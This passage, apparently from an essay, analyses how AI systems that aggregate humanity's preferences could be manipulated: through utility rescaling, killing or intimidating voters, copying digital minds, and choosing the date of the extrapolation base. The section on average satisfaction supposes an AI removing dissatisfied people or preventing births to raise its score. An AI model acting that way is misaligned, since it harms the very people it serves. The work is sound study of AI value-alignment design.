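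In the worst case for Bob, his favourite is the worst option for all eight billion other people, and they all agree on which option is best. He still wins if

√*N* > 8,000,000,000 × √12 ≈ 2.77 × 10¹⁰,

which means that *N* must be more than about 7.7 × 10²⁰, or roughly 10²¹. With fewer options he can outvote fewer people:

| Number of options | Bob's lead for his favourite | People he can outvote if they all oppose him |
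|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 28 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 288 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | About 289,000 |
| 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 28 billion | 8 billion |

The calculation assumes a finite list of options that all count equally towards the variance, evenly spread utilities for everyone but Bob, and a system that picks the highest total. It also assumes that everyone else agrees with one another, which is very unlikely. If their preferences were independent, they would mostly cancel out. The total for their best option would then be far lower, and Bob would need only about 400 billion options.

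Even 10²¹ options is not many for an AI that plans the future in detail, since just seventy yes-or-no questions have 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, possible sets of answers. Cederborg argues that ordinary people would find many of these futures nearly perfect and many others nearly as bad as possible, because small changes hardly matter to these people. Bob, by contrast, might want the AI to build one exact successor, correct in every detail. The same flaw affects two related ways of rescaling.

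The designers could merge similar futures to shorten the list. With only 100 options, Bob could outvote just two people. But whoever decides which futures are similar would control how much influence Bob has. The system could instead scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, as normalised range voting does with ballots. Bob's favourite would then lead by only 1, like anyone else's. That works if the system can read people's true preferences, but if it relies on what they report, people can still gain by exaggerating their middle scores.

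Under variance rescaling, a system that relied on reports would do even worse, because anyone could claim to be like Bob. A system that reads minds would require a real Bob, and there may not be one, but somebody could build one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give digital minds very unusual preferences, such as wanting only for a particular red button to be pressed. If the base included digital minds, a developer who wanted one exact future would need to add only a single mind that wanted only that future.

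### Killing, births and copies

Designers can fix the rule for who counts without fixing which people meet it. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The AI country is about to launch a superintelligence that will follow the values of all living humans. The armed country kills everyone in the AI country, and the superintelligence then follows the values of the survivors. Suppose the AI country had 60 percent of the world's people, who all wanted some number to be 0, and the armed country had the other 40 percent, who all wanted it to be 100. The attack would raise the average preference from 40 to 100.

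This is awkward for a proposal that aims to remove reasons for conflict. A universal base gives the second country less to fear from the AI, since its people already have 40 percent of the influence. If the AI were going to follow only the first country's wishes, the second would have more reason to attack, but it could achieve its aim by destroying the computers. With a universal base, it gains influence by killing the first country's people. The survivors' extrapolated selves might be ashamed of the attack, but their shame would not put the victims' wishes back into the average.

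Baum thinks the general prohibition on murder may limit such killing, and that usually only a state could kill on the necessary scale. A state might decide that control of a superintelligence justifies the consequences, and it might also misjudge them. For example, governments had spent decades considering nuclear war before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker's own population.

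Past killings have already changed humanity's average preferences. Baum argues that without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas. He reports that they tend to place more value on non-human life and future generations, so their reduced numbers would lead an AI that follows today's population to give both less weight. Nobody can calculate the exact difference, partly because imported diseases might have killed many people even if the migrants had meant no harm.

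Less extreme methods also work. White Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, long used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Intimidation would be less effective against coherent extrapolated volition, which includes people whether or not they take part. But if the system needed a detailed scan of each person's brain, someone could keep opponents away from the scanners. Governments have also tried to influence who is born. Baum mentions Israeli policies meant partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and forced sterilisation in many countries.

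Digital minds could change the population much faster. Shulman and Bostrom explain that anyone with enough hardware could copy one as easily as any other software. A mind that doubled its numbers every day would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Their paper is mainly about such minds' claims to resources, but a rule that gave every mind an equal vote would let whoever owned the most hardware choose the result.

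An owner could also replace voters. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting outdated minds and running newer ones on the same machines. If the newer version had different values, an upgrade could change millions of votes overnight while the population stayed the same size.

### When removing people counts as an improvement

So far, a human attacker has changed the population. An AI designed to maximize average satisfaction might have its own reason to do so, since removing dissatisfied people raises the average. The same problem is a familiar objection to average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. If three people have welfare levels of 2, 5 and 8, the average is 5. Killing the least happy person raises it to 6.5 without making anyone better off.

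Defenders of the view can reply that the average should cover the whole lives of everyone who ever lives. Suppose the least happy of three people would have a lifetime welfare of 40 and the other two 100 each, for an average of 80. If the AI kills the least happy person halfway through their life, their lifetime welfare might be 20, and the average would fall to 73.3. Averaging this way removes the reason to kill, but not the reason to prevent the births of people who would have below-average lives. If the least happy person had never been born, the average would be 100.

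An AI that maximised total welfare would have no such reason to remove people whose lives are worth living. It would instead have a reason to add people, and the easiest to add might be digital minds that need very little to be satisfied. The objection doesn't apply directly to Yudkowsky's proposal, which uses people's wishes to decide what to do rather than aiming for a high average. But it would apply to an AI that kept recalculating humanity's wishes from whoever was alive and judged itself by how well it satisfied them.

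### Dates, the dead and caps on copies

The designers could count everyone who was alive on a certain date, whatever happened to them later. In Baum's scenario, the average would stay at 40 after the attack, so the attacker would gain nothing. Copies made after that date would not count. The designers should announce the date only after it has passed, because a future date would give people time to kill others or make copies. The system would also need records good enough to extrapolate people who had since died, and an attacker might destroy those records. People born after the date would have no say, and their number would grow every year. Designers who knew how populations had changed could also pick the date that suited them.

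An extrapolation base that included everyone who ever lived would count the victims of past genocides, but not the descendants they never had, who account for most of the missing population in Baum's example. The living would also become a minority, since far more people have died than are alive now. Extrapolation might correct many old beliefs, but very little is known about most of the dead, so the system would have to infer their wishes from the few who left records, who were often the rich and powerful. A narrower rule could include, among the dead, only people killed in order to change the result. That would remove the motive for the crime without letting the dead outnumber the living, though someone would have to decide which killings qualified.

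Identical copies of a mind could share one vote, so that making more copies would not add votes. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is a new person, the cap denies equal treatment to someone who did nothing wrong. Copies also become less alike as they have different experiences, and a developer could avoid the cap by making a million minds that differ slightly from the start.

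The cap could instead apply to all digital minds together, at, say, 10 percent of total influence, so that they could never outvote humanity. But a developer who made nine new minds for every existing one would take nine tenths of that share from the existing minds, much as fake accounts on Tournesol can dilute the votes of genuine untrusted users.

### Limits from outside the group

Baum rejects doing nothing about manipulation, because an AI that followed a heavily biased average would defeat the purpose of consulting society. He suggests ordinary measures such as law enforcement, diplomacy to prevent wars, and public debate about AI ethics. He also recommends watching how AI systems based on social choice develop and adding protections as those systems become more important.

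Any such protection needs a way to tell good manipulations from bad ones, and Baum offers three standards. A manipulation may be bad because it breaks a rule that society has chosen, because it makes the decisions on standing, measurement or aggregation worse, or because it is wrong under an independent ethical theory. Killing opponents is bad by the first standard wherever a society has voted to outlaw murder. It is not bad by the second if only the living have standing, because the dead no longer count. If someone builds the AI in a country whose laws don't come from its people, the first standard doesn't rule out the killing either, and only an independent ethical theory can.

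Baum therefore suggests that designers might drop social choice and have the AI promote something like happiness directly. An attacker could then gain nothing by changing what people value, but might still gain by changing how much beings can feel. He also proposes a hybrid in which the AI mainly maximises total happiness but follows the group's choices when doing so wouldn't significantly reduce that total. People would keep a good deal of control over their lives, and no manipulation of the group could lead the AI to do something terrible.

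The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe would be a problem for this hybrid. Some might get far more happiness than humans from the same resources. Almost anything humans chose to do with those resources would then significantly reduce total happiness, so the hybrid would leave humans very little to decide. Designers could avoid this by choosing a different limit, such as a list of rights.

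Yudkowsky objects to writing a list of rights into the first version. The AI recognizes a right only if someone programs it in, and programmers who did so would be imposing their morality on everyone else. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would rather let humanity's extrapolated wishes produce a bill of rights, and he guesses that they would.

This objection is stronger against a long list of limits than a short one. Programmers who choose an extrapolation base have already imposed a moral view, so leaving out every other limit doesn't make them neutral. Some limits also pass Yudkowsky's own test, because enemies could advise each other to adopt them. A rule that nobody gains influence by killing members of the base protects both al-Qaeda's programmers and American ones, and each side could want it without accepting the other's values. A rule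 to maximise total happiness would fail that test, because many people on both sides would reject it.
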